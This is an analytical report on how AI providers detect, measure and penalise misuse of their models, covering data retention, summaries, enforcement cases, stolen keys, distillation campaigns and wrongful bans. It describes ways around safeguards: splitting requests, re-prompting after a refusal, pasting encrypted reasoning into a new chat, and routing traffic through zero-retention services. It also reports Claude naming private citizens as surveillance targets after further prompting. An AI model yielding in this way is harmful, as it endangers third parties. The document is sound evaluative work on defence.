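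The Risk Report provides some evidence from real use. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen misusers take over an account or key and use it to attack the customer who owned it. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, so this kind of monitoring can catch misuse that screening each request separately misses. Calculating a detection rate, however, would require knowing how many such attacks there were. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a similar limitation because its case studies start from operations the company had already found.

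A provider could measure how much retaining customers' text improves detection. It would plant, say, 100 staged misuse campaigns in stored traffic from customers who had agreed to this, then run one monitor that sees single requests and another that sees whole accounts. Both would have to raise the same number of false alarms, because any monitor can catch more by flagging more. If the first found 40 campaigns and the second found 70, retention would have raised the detection rate by 30 percentage points. Repeating the test with one day, one week and 30 days of text would show how long the provider needs to keep it. If the monitor could find 68 of the 100 campaigns with a week of text, customers could fairly ask why the provider wanted to keep a month.

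### Summaries in place of conversations

Providers have also tried to learn about misuse from summaries, without anyone reading the underlying conversations. In Anthropic's system, described in *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024), a model first extracts the topic and other features of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar conversations, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts never see groups with too few people, and the model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone.

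Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the usage policy, but the pattern across accounts did. Clio also showed that Anthropic's ordinary classifiers had missed some harmful text when users asked for a translation and had flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs. A provider can thus learn something about both missed misuse and false alarms without reading individual conversations.

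In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. That is good enough for learning what people use a model for, but much less useful for finding misuse, because misuse is rare. If a summary put 6 per cent of ten million requests in the wrong group, 600,000 would be misplaced, and the 100 bad ones could easily go unnoticed among them. Clio is better suited to finding many accounts doing the same thing.

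Its privacy protection has the same effect, because a minimum group size hides a lone thief as well as a lone patient asking about an illness. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers a stricter version based on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published summary would be almost the same if any one conversation were missing. A summary with that guarantee can show that a type of scam is spreading, but it cannot reliably reveal a misuser who had only one conversation.

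For safety work, Anthropic relaxed the protection and let a small number of authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. It also ran Clio on some API traffic, but left out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. To include them, it would have to summarise each conversation before deleting it, and keep the summary. A bank might let Anthropic keep a label such as "rewriting payment software", but a law firm could object that even the topic of a conversation is privileged.

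## What providers report catching, and what they missed

A provider reporting on real traffic knows only about the misuse it found, unlike researchers who plant misuse in a test and know the total. Its reports can still show what a working system catches and sometimes what gave a misuser away.

The fullest report is the September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes campaigns by Chinese AI companies to copy Claude's abilities through false accounts, and 37 other cases: ten of surveillance, nine influence campaigns, six hacking groups, six cases related to conventional weapons, five in biology and one network of dating apps. Anthropic picked these 37 because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical.

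The misusers in all 37 cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no such misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, for which it had introduced its 30-day rule in June. The stronger safeguards on those models may have turned misusers away. One researcher working on bird flu, for example, stayed on two of Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers blocked the work on better ones. Alternatively, Anthropic may have missed misuse of Fable and Mythos. The cases can't show whether the 30-day rule works. In most of them, Anthropic describes what people wrote, so it must have stored their text even without the rule.

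### How the cases came to light

The table sorts the 37 cases by the first clue that Anthropic mentions.

| First clue | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocked a request | 1 | A grant application for research on enhancing a virus |
| "Internal detections" | 2 | An election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia; writers for Russian state media |
| Internal investigations | 9 | A fake-news operation in Bangladesh; rocket-guidance software in Yemen |
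| A tip from outside | 2 | A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic; political posts in Kenya |
| A complaint from a victim | 0 | |
| Not stated | 23 | All six hacking groups; all ten surveillance cases |

"Internal detections" are probably automated, but they could come from classifiers that score one request or from software that compares many. "Internal investigations" suggests the work of analysts, though something must have prompted them to look. Anthropic doesn't explicitly attribute any of the 37 discoveries to a pattern across accounts, even though it often linked accounts later. Anthropic has good reason to be vague, because misusers who know how others were caught can avoid being caught the same way.

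Some clues to misuse were visible without access to prompts. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to fill about 70 invented news websites with slanted articles. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical stories about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anyone watching the sites could have noticed this, including a provider operating under zero data retention (ZDR).

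The two tips suggest that a lack of stored text is not always providers' main problem. In Kenya, the operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic began investigating after OpenAI told it about a returning offender on OpenAI's own platform. In the Central African Republic, the operator told Claude to work pro-Russian talking points into news stories and remove signs that a machine had written them. Anthropic began that investigation after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. Single requests already showed much of what both operators were doing, so storing more text would not obviously have helped.

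### What one request would have shown

Anthropic seldom says whether a single request would have exposed an operation, so the last column below is a judgement based on the requests Anthropic describes.

| Operation | Known scale | Known duration | Would one request have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Not given | Probably: its agents rewrote malware whenever security products recognised it |
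| Hacking group in Changsha, China | About 50 organisations targeted | At least a month | The attacks, probably; the search for software flaws, probably not |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | A month | Probably, but it would have pointed to the owner of a stolen key |
| Iranian malware author | 16 single-user organisations on Claude | Not given | Only if the request was openly malicious |
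| Bangladeshi fake-news operator | 29 accounts, at least 1,500 headlines | Not given | Probably: a program ordered invented news in fixed batches |
| Chinese dating-app studio | 4,700 false personas, at least 25,000 people contacted | Two weeks observed | No |
| Procurement manager in Moscow | One account, five lines of purchasing | Not given | Seldom |

The operation against roughly 50 organisations best illustrates what comparing requests can add. Anthropic traced it to Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, two of them undergraduates studying computing. They copied students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Meanwhile, their AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws and tested attacks on copies of them in a lab. A security firm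 might order the same research for its clients. But the group also tried to break into government organisations that used the same kinds of network equipment it was studying, and comparing the two activities would make an innocent purpose much less plausible.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the group through this comparison. It also doesn't say how many accounts it banned or how much time passed between the first attack and the first alert. So the case shows that the evidence existed across requests, but not that Anthropic's monitor used it.

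The group's notes may also have made per-request screening easier. Its agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each new session could continue from the last. If the software loaded those notes into a prompt, one request could contain the history of the whole campaign. In hundreds of sessions, an operator working for the United Arab Emirates likewise used a standing file that described a "coordinated transatlantic and regional operation" against the Muslim Brotherhood. The thief in the earlier example, who asks for a scanner on Monday and a password-guesser on Thursday, leaves no such summary, but people who automate long campaigns often need one because a model doesn't retain information from the previous session.

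Splitting the work helped the Iranian malware author. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the author broke projects into small web-development tasks across later sessions. This is evidence from real use that the method tested in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* works at least some of the time. Anthropic doesn't report how often the split requests succeeded, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

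Users also sometimes got past a refusal by asking again. Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a user tied to China's public security services. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

In the dating-app case, even the full text might not have been enough to detect the misuse. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic writes that neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any exchange. Comparing accounts would have revealed thousands of personas with similar instructions, but a legitimate companion service might also have these. The studio deceived users by advertising the personas as real people, so someone had to look at the apps to detect it.

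The Moscow case is less clear than Anthropic makes it sound. Anthropic rightly calls the manager's quote requests, tender documents and supplier searches "individually mundane", but the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described evading European trade controls. A classifier that recognised one of those briefings could have detected the misuse without the other material.

### Attacks through stolen keys

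Anthropic said in its August Risk Report, according to ai.rud.is, that it caught several attacks through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests. This is the strongest evidence Anthropic has published for data retention.

The word "only" is plausible, because Anthropic's classifiers checked the same traffic one request at a time and the company could look up whether any of them had fired. But ai.rud.is' account leaves out the number of attacks and customers, the dates, how long each attack lasted, and how many false alarms the search produced. It is also unclear whether Anthropic needed the text. If stored classifier scores and a sudden change in usage would have revealed the attacks, a provider could have caught them under ZDR. If the clue was in the wording, we still don't know whether a week of text would have been enough. The statement is therefore much better evidence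 for cross-request monitoring in general than for any particular retention window.

The threat report contains one such case, in which a Russian-speaking extortionist tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's production keys, then used them to continue attacking the vendor and others. Anthropic describes the attacker's methods in detail but does not say what first alerted it to the attacker.

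In two other cases, attackers used stolen keys for weeks. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, used one customer's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In the earlier example, where a thief pays $500 for a key and earns $200 a day, three weeks would bring a profit of $3,700. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Anthropic may have let some of this activity continue while it gathered evidence. If not, its monitoring was far too slow to make the theft unprofitable.

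The keys' owners might have noticed sooner by comparing their own request counts with the provider's, but Anthropic doesn't credit any discovery to an owner who did this.

It also doesn't say whether any of the stolen keys belonged to customers with ZDR. If any did, the confidentiality promised to those customers would also have covered the thief's use. In the announcement of its customer-held system, Anthropic cites stolen enterprise credentials as a reason for monitoring but describes no actual cases.

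### A platform that used zero retention as cover

One biology case does involve ZDR. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system, and to build viruses with those mutations. Such research can help vaccine developers, but Anthropic looked further because the work was planned at a military institute.

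Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform routed their traffic through computers in the United States and used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service to hide the content. Anthropic could still investigate, partly because the platform's developers carelessly used Claude for their own programming outside the ZDR channel, through resellers and false accounts. There, they described the researchers as customers who were sensitive to blocked requests.

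If the developers had also worked under ZDR, Anthropic would probably have had little more than the blocked request. Its per-request classifier stopped that exchange, as ZDR allows, but Anthropic seems to have learned about the wider operation largely from accounts with stored text. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the researchers continued to reach its models through "ZDR partners". The approval process for ZDR covers the partners, but the researchers had only indirect access through them.

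The case shows that people use ZDR to hide things from a provider. It provides almost no evidence of how often this happens, because Anthropic discovered the arrangement through one request that a classifier recognised. In two other biology cases, on toxins and venoms, the classifier let most of the work through by design, since the compounds could become medicines as well as poisons. Investigators might never have noticed a similar project that stayed entirely under ZDR.

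### What Anthropic missed among its contractors

Anthropic's worst reported monitoring failures in this period involved people who worked for its suppliers and had nothing to do with customer confidentiality.

In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. According to The Next Web, they used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. This access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology.

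Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the exposure had already lasted for weeks. For deterrence, how long misuse goes unnoticed usually matters much more than how long the ban takes after that. The contractors didn't reach customers' data or the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the access ran through the suppliers' systems instead of Anthropic's main API.

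In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs after the misuse and judged the risk low. So the logs existed while the misuse was happening, but either nobody had searched them for this kind of misuse or the search had missed it.

In the other failure, 133 million exchanges with contractors ran without biology filters over eleven months. The Next Web reports that a model later searched the transcripts and marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams, about 380 came from people hired to test the safeguards by attacking them, and 62 came from others. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the testers' transcripts, and found nothing worse than a handful of conversations that could have served good or bad purposes.

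The testers' transcripts deserve more suspicion than that sample suggests. In a footnote, Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers during this period, and a tester would have had a good excuse for asking about weapons. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were innocent, up to about 35 of the 380 could have been misuse, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The published accounts also don't mention a random sample of the transcripts the model did not flag, so nobody can estimate how much misuse it missed.

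Anthropic concluded that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as quoted by The Next Web, and raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". thezvi agrees that the possibility of similar mistakes is the main worry. Someone may get past the classifiers by finding a route where they aren't running, and laboratory measurements of the classifiers' accuracy don't cover that.

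### Why the cases don't give a detection rate

Enforcement reports can't be used to calculate a detection rate, which is the share of misusers that providers find. The reports cover only some of the misusers found and give no estimate of how many misusers there were in total.

Suppose misusers run 1,000 campaigns from accounts with stored text and 200 from accounts under ZDR. If the provider finds 30 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, it will have 300 ordinary cases and ten ZDR cases to report. ZDR would then account for 3 per cent of the reported cases but 17 per cent of the misuse. A small number of reported ZDR cases therefore doesn't prove that ZDR customers are unusually honest or that ZDR hides a lot of misuse, since either could produce it.

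The misusers that a provider catches are likely to be more careless than the rest. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and hid their location, but repeatedly named their employers to Claude. A drone developer, spy or fraudster who revealed nothing like that would be harder to find and much harder to describe in a report. The published cases are even less representative, because Anthropic chose the most striking ones and left out the routine ones.

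Anthropic came somewhat closer to a proper count when it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and reported harmless results along with worrying ones. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it searched or how it decided which ones belonged to such institutions, and it couldn't have searched text that no longer existed.

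Anthropic regularly publishes totals by detection method for images of child abuse. Its Transparency Hub lists 12,614 reports from fingerprint matching in the first half of 2026, 2,018 from a classifier for unknown images and 193 other reports of child exploitation. Fingerprint matching, which recognises known images, therefore produced about 85 per cent of the reports. A similar breakdown for hacking and surveillance would account for 16 of the 23 cases in the "not stated" row of the table above. Such totals still wouldn't show how many images or campaigns went undetected.

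### Figures that would help

Providers could make a rough estimate of their detection rate from outside tips if they recorded which of the reported operations they had already found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. A provider could treat its own discoveries as the first catch and outsiders' tips as the second. If outsiders reported 20 operations in a year and the provider already knew about 12 of them, its detection rate would be about 60 per cent. If it had found 90 operations itself that year, the best estimate of the total would be 150.

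The method assumes that the two catches are independent. Outsiders mostly notice operations that reach the public, and those may also be easier for the provider to find, so the true rate would probably be lower than 60 per cent. The method would work badly for fraud that nobody outside the provider traces to an AI model. Some of the data it needs is available. Besides the two tips, Anthropic mentions a report Microsoft published in July on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks used by the Russian espionage group. But the number of tips about operations that Anthropic had already found is missing.

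Providers can do the same count for stolen keys. When a customer reports a theft, the provider can check whether its monitor had already flagged that key and, if so, how many days earlier. Publishing the share of stolen keys it had flagged would test the claim about compromised accounts far better than reporting "several" does.

Anthropic has already published results of this kind, including unflattering ones, for a different monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by AI agents in its employees' work. According to thezvi, a second round of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases discarded most of the real problems the first had caught. Anthropic could publish similar results for the monitor that checks its customers.

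A provider could start by measuring flags per million requests under ZDR. Anthropic keeps classifier results under its ZDR agreements, so it could compare that rate with the rate for similar customers whose text it stores. A higher rate under ZDR might mean more misuse or just more security firms among those customers. Reviewers could partly determine which by reading the flagged sessions, which Anthropic's terms allow it to keep.

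That comparison leaves out misuse that no single request reveals. The most useful figure for this would be the share of confirmed campaigns, among accounts with stored text, in which no per-request classifier ever fired. If 30 out of 100 confirmed campaigns had produced no such flag, a provider without stored text would have missed those 30, except any it could have found from billing records, network addresses or a tip. Misusers who seek out ZDR may well be more careful than average, so the share missed among them could be larger. Anthropic said it caught several of the attacks only by looking across requests, so it must have checked whether single requests had been flagged, at least for the compromised accounts.

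## What detected misusers lose, and how easily they return

Penalties for detected misusers range from losing a single answer to prosecution. Providers can impose most of the milder penalties under zero data retention, because these require only an account and a classifier score. To impose the heaviest penalties, a provider usually has to show someone else what the misuser asked for.

| Penalty | Example | Does the provider need stored text? |
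|---|---|---|
| Refusal, or a weaker model | Anthropic passes blocked biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5 | No |
| Warning | OpenAI notifies the account holder | No |
| Limits on use | Google may impose temporary limits, and Anthropic may throttle an account | No |
| Loss of an account | OpenAI banned accounts that extracted its models' hidden reasoning | No, but without text it can't easily check for mistakes |
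| Loss of an organisation's access | OpenAI cuts off organisations whose requests keep scoring high for dangerous biology or chemistry | The same |
| Warning other companies | OpenAI told Anthropic about the operator of a political campaign in Kenya | Not for network addresses or payment details |
| Civil suit | Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 | Not to show that somebody used a stolen key |
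| Report to the police | OpenAI considered one months before a school shooting in Canada, and decided against it | Almost always |

A user who receives only a warning loses nothing. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* calls it "a notice, not an immediate suspension", though further violations can lead to restrictions or a permanent ban. A warning is probably enough to stop a careless employee at the bank, but a thief who gets one can finish quickly or switch to another key.

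Published counts of bans are large but hard to interpret. WebIndia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for one type of misuse, copying its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted and reported just over 40 networks since February 2024. The two figures are compatible because one network can include thousands of accounts. Neither shows how many of the banned people came back or how many appealed. If new accounts are easy to get, a high weekly count may mainly measure how fast misusers replace their accounts.

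### Copying models through false accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies routinely distil their own models, but US providers forbid competitors from copying theirs this way. Competitors who do so need so many answers that they must keep replacing the accounts they lose. Their campaigns are therefore the best available evidence on the cost of replacing accounts.

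Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes three campaigns to copy Claude, which it attributes to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 false accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies bought it from commercial resellers, which spread the traffic over many accounts and several cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

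When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, within hours according to Just Security. If a replacement takes six hours, an operator whose accounts last one day still has access 80 per cent of the time. The operators could also redirect their accounts quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

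Anthropic responded by tightening checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which were the easiest to set up falsely. A larger campaign followed. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 false accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, compared with about 670 in the February report. There is no sign in these numbers that accounts had become scarce, although the operators were different and the campaign might have been larger still without the new checks.

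China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations about distillation as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Estimates of replacement cost depend little on which companies were behind the accounts.

The cost of a ban to such an operator depends on how many exchanges each account produces before the provider bans it. At $20 an account, an account that produces 1,150 exchanges costs less than 2 cents per exchange. If the provider caught every account after 50 exchanges, the cost would rise to 40 cents per exchange. Each account would be just as easy to replace, but the operator would have to do it 23 times as often.

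#### The price of access without an account

Misusers do not have to open accounts. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes an open market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that offer access to Claude for as little as 10 per cent of the official price. A misuser who moves to one after a ban may therefore pay less than before. The reseller can keep control of the account, and if the provider closes it, the reseller bears the loss. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) lists this arrangement among the ways people get around providers' terms.

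The low price is partly deceptive. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* attributes the discount to stolen credentials, weaker models sold under Claude's name, and the resale of customers' prompts and answers as training data. A spy would probably care that prompts are resold, though a fraudster may not. Someone who needs the strongest model can't be sure of getting it. Lost access is therefore harder to replace for the misusers who depend most on quality or secrecy.

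Large operators prepare for bans. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), report that the companies behind Chinese distillation campaigns automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. The agencies also write that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies to that model, so keeping a month of text evidently didn't prevent the copying, though it may have limited it.

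### What raised the cost

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that blocking valuable answers can be more effective than banning accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the model's working notes, which OpenAI withholds from users because competitors could train on them. The operators copied an encrypted piece of reasoning from one conversation into another, then asked the model to write it out in plain text.

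In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports that the activity began at a low level in early July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes that its post gave no technical evidence for this.

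Those figures amount to only four matching prompts per user over the two days. A rule that acted on accounts with ten flags would have missed the typical account. Spreading the prompts across so many accounts makes sense only if accounts are cheap, or if the operators were sending a few prompts through each of many accounts that resellers already used for something else.

OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its monitoring of networks and fixed the flaw. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese article about a later OpenAI post, dates the fix to September. According to the article, OpenAI now removes whole networks of linked accounts together to make copying slower and more expensive. Removing them together addresses the weakness of banning accounts one at a time.

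The later post, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, appeared in November and reports tests in which automated attackers tried to extract reasoning from an earlier request. According to WebIndia123, they succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, an attacker would need about two attempts per success against GPT-6 Astra and 500 against GPT-6.2 Astra.

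If an account costs $20 and lasts for four attempts, each piece of reasoning would cost the attacker about $9 in accounts at a 54 per cent success rate, and $2,500 at 0.2 per cent. To get the same increase from identity checks alone, OpenAI would have to raise the price of an account from $20 to $5,400. Real attackers may find methods that the automated ones didn't, so the true increase is probably smaller.

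The model and its classifiers do this blocking as each request arrives, so it should work under ZDR. But it protects only the hidden reasoning. Competitors can still train on ordinary answers, which a provider can't withhold from paying customers.

The US agencies advise providers that suspect distillation to alter those answers subtly, so that the copied data is less useful. Copiers may notice, since they already test the quality of what they receive, according to the same advisory. An honest customer under suspicion might not notice, and would keep using slightly worse answers without knowing there was anything to appeal. If a bank were using the service to write payment code, the altered answers could do more harm than a refusal.

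The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. A provider can do both without reading or storing prompts.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A lawsuit can reach people whom a ban wouldn't trouble. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the theft and resale of access to AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that the group collected credentials that customers had exposed in public sources. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) adds that members sold the access with instructions for making forbidden content, such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

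By February 2025 Microsoft had identified four of the ten, who used the names Fiz, Drago, cg-dot and Asakuri. It placed them in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but had not named them, according to Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits*.

Microsoft says in its amended complaint that it identified the first defendant through "investigation and discovery". In discovery, a party to a lawsuit can obtain evidence from others that a provider acting alone can't demand. The suit also helped informally because, Information Security Buzz reported, members of the group quarrelled and speculated about one another's identities after Microsoft seized their website. Some also published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, which led to attempts at harassment.

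Microsoft was preparing criminal referrals when it named the four. It's unclear whether any defendant has since paid damages or faced prosecution. An American judgment poses little threat to someone living in Iran, but more to someone living in Britain or the United States. The main thing all four have lost so far may be their anonymity, and losing it makes it harder to start again under a new name.

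The case suggests that a provider may still be able to bring a civil suit over a stolen key under ZDR. The provider would have to show that the defendant used somebody else's credentials, and it could show much of that with account records, network addresses and the owner's testimony. It would need prompts or answers mainly to show what the defendant used the access for. A front company uses its own key, so a suit against it would depend on the prompts and answers that the provider had promised not to keep.

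### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to tell the police

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, before killing herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. CGTN (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that conversations describing violent scenarios had triggered an internal review and that employees debated whether to tell the police.

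OpenAI later explained its reasoning in a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered the policy breach and whether to refer the case to law enforcement. OpenAI wrote that the reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral at the time. It promised to cooperate with the investigation and to keep working with Canada's federal and provincial governments.

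The reviewers could read the conversations but found it hard to decide what they meant. A higher threshold for reporting users to the police leaves more of the dangerous ones unreported, while a lower threshold sends officers to the homes of more people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

The ban could do little to prevent the attack. It took away a chatbot and ended OpenAI's view of what the person wrote on that account. The threat of prosecution also has little effect on someone who expects to die. A referral to the police might have prevented deaths, but only if there was already a plan for them to find and interrupt.

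#### If the provider held only a category and a severity

Suppose the conversations had instead taken place in the chat assistant of a business that used OpenAI's customer-held monitoring. OpenAI would receive an alert with a category, such as violence, and a severity. Those two labels don't include a target, a date or a weapon, so OpenAI could not use them to judge whether the planning was credible and imminent. It might not know who the person was either, because customers can send a scrambled identifier for each end user. In its report to the police, OpenAI would name the company and say that one of its users had written something alarming.

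Reporting every such alert would overwhelm the police. If 2,000 accounts a year produced a severe alert for violence, and two of the users were planning an attack, the police would receive 1,000 names for each planner. If reviewers could read the text and rule out 95 per cent of the innocent users without also ruling out either planner, about 50 names would remain for each planner.

The provider could still make a narrower report, telling the police the time of the alert, the customer's name and where the customer stores the record, so that they could ask a court to order its release. It would have to act quickly, because the record expires after 30 days. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban, by which time such a record would have expired. A contract could let the provider order the customer to preserve a particular record without opening it.

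Usually the better first step would be to make sure the customer has read the alert. A customer such as a school or an employer may know the person, can read the conversation, and can call the police itself. This fails if the customer ignores its alerts or is itself the danger. For those cases, a contract could let an independent reviewer open the record only when an alert passes a stated severity. The customer would lose some confidentiality, but only for the conversations most likely to justify it.

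### Identity checks and vetted access

Providers can also make banned accounts harder to replace by checking customers before any misuse occurs. Anthropic checks education and research accounts, and Morelli's *Chinese proxy networks sell Claude API access at 90% off* reports that it also began live biometric verification of new accounts in April 2026. The resellers continued to operate, and the campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba began late that month. Its operators may have used accounts opened before the check began, paid real people to pass it, or gone through a cloud company that didn't apply it.

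Verification could still help if it made each account more expensive. At $100 an account, the 1,150 exchanges per account in that campaign would have cost about 9 cents each, which a company training a competing model could easily afford. If Anthropic had also caught each account after 50 exchanges, the cost would have been $2 per exchange, or about $58 million for the whole campaign. An identity check is therefore worth much more to a provider that detects misuse quickly.

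OpenAI has restricted how many paid accounts can share a device or a payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Under a limit of five accounts per card, 15,000 accounts would need 3,000 cards. The same article reports that OpenAI's usage policies of 20 November require companies to get approval to resell access to its models. That rule could matter more than the card limit, because one reseller may serve thousands of misusers whom the provider never deals with directly.

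These measures also burden honest users. If a million new customers each spent five minutes on an identity check, it would take them about 83,000 hours. Others can't pass the check at all, because they live where the provider doesn't sell its service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out that many researchers who publish at leading AI conferences work in such places, and that official prices can be prohibitive for students. It finds that these limits help to create demand for unofficial resellers. Some of those resellers sell their customers' prompts, so a rule meant to keep out misusers can leave honest researchers with much less privacy than ordinary customers have.

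Vetted access goes further, because the provider examines an organisation before letting it use a particular model. Anthropic does this for the Mythos models and for ZDR. Its Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend software against attack, was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. A vetted organisation that loses its place can't buy another for $20, so the provider has longer to find misuse before it becomes profitable. Vetting therefore suits customers whose text the provider can't keep, because their misuse is likely to be detected slowly.

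The review also suits large companies best. A two-person security firm may do work as legitimate as a bank's but lack both the paperwork and the reputation to get through the review. While the firm waits, it has to defend its clients with a weaker model, whereas attackers who use stolen keys skip the review.

A provider that vets an organisation hasn't vetted everyone who can access the model through it. The contractors who got into Mythos Preview worked for Anthropic's suppliers, and the chikungunya researchers kept accessing Claude through approved ZDR partners after Anthropic banned their accounts. A provider could require partners to name the organisations they serve. This would reveal more about the partners' business, but not the content of any request.

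### Wrongful bans and appeals

A mistaken ban harms an honest customer more when they have more to lose. In early November 2026, many people reported on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts, often without an email. 机器之心 found that most of the reports came from people who had shared accounts or resold access, but some users said they had done neither. OpenAI had not commented, so outsiders could not tell how many bans were mistakes. 机器之心 also described an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after some reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account after 11 days.

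Losing an account for 11 days might mean lost notes and a delayed project for a person, but if a bank's software depends on the model, it could leave the bank's clients without a service they use.

*False "Distillation" claim on account with no response*, a post on OpenAI's forum, is one customer's unverified report of a ban that may have followed the theft of an API key. The poster writes that their company noticed $100 of unexplained use and replaced its key at once, but OpenAI banned its account a week later for "Distillation". The company's appeal went unanswered, and OpenAI banned a second account for "Recidivism". If the story is accurate and a thief caused the extra use, the whole penalty fell on the victim, and measures meant to keep misusers from returning prevented an honest customer from working while it waited for an answer.

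Another forum user, in *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, describes an appeal that failed within seconds, presumably without a person looking at it. Providers may be drawn to automatic rejection because most appeals probably deserve to fail. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, 200 of them by mistake. If half of the wrongly banned customers appeal, and 5 per cent of the misusers do, the provider receives 590 appeals, of which 100 are justified. Rejecting them all would be correct in about five cases out of six, but no honest customer would get their account back. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each case could read the evidence in all 590 in about 200 hours.

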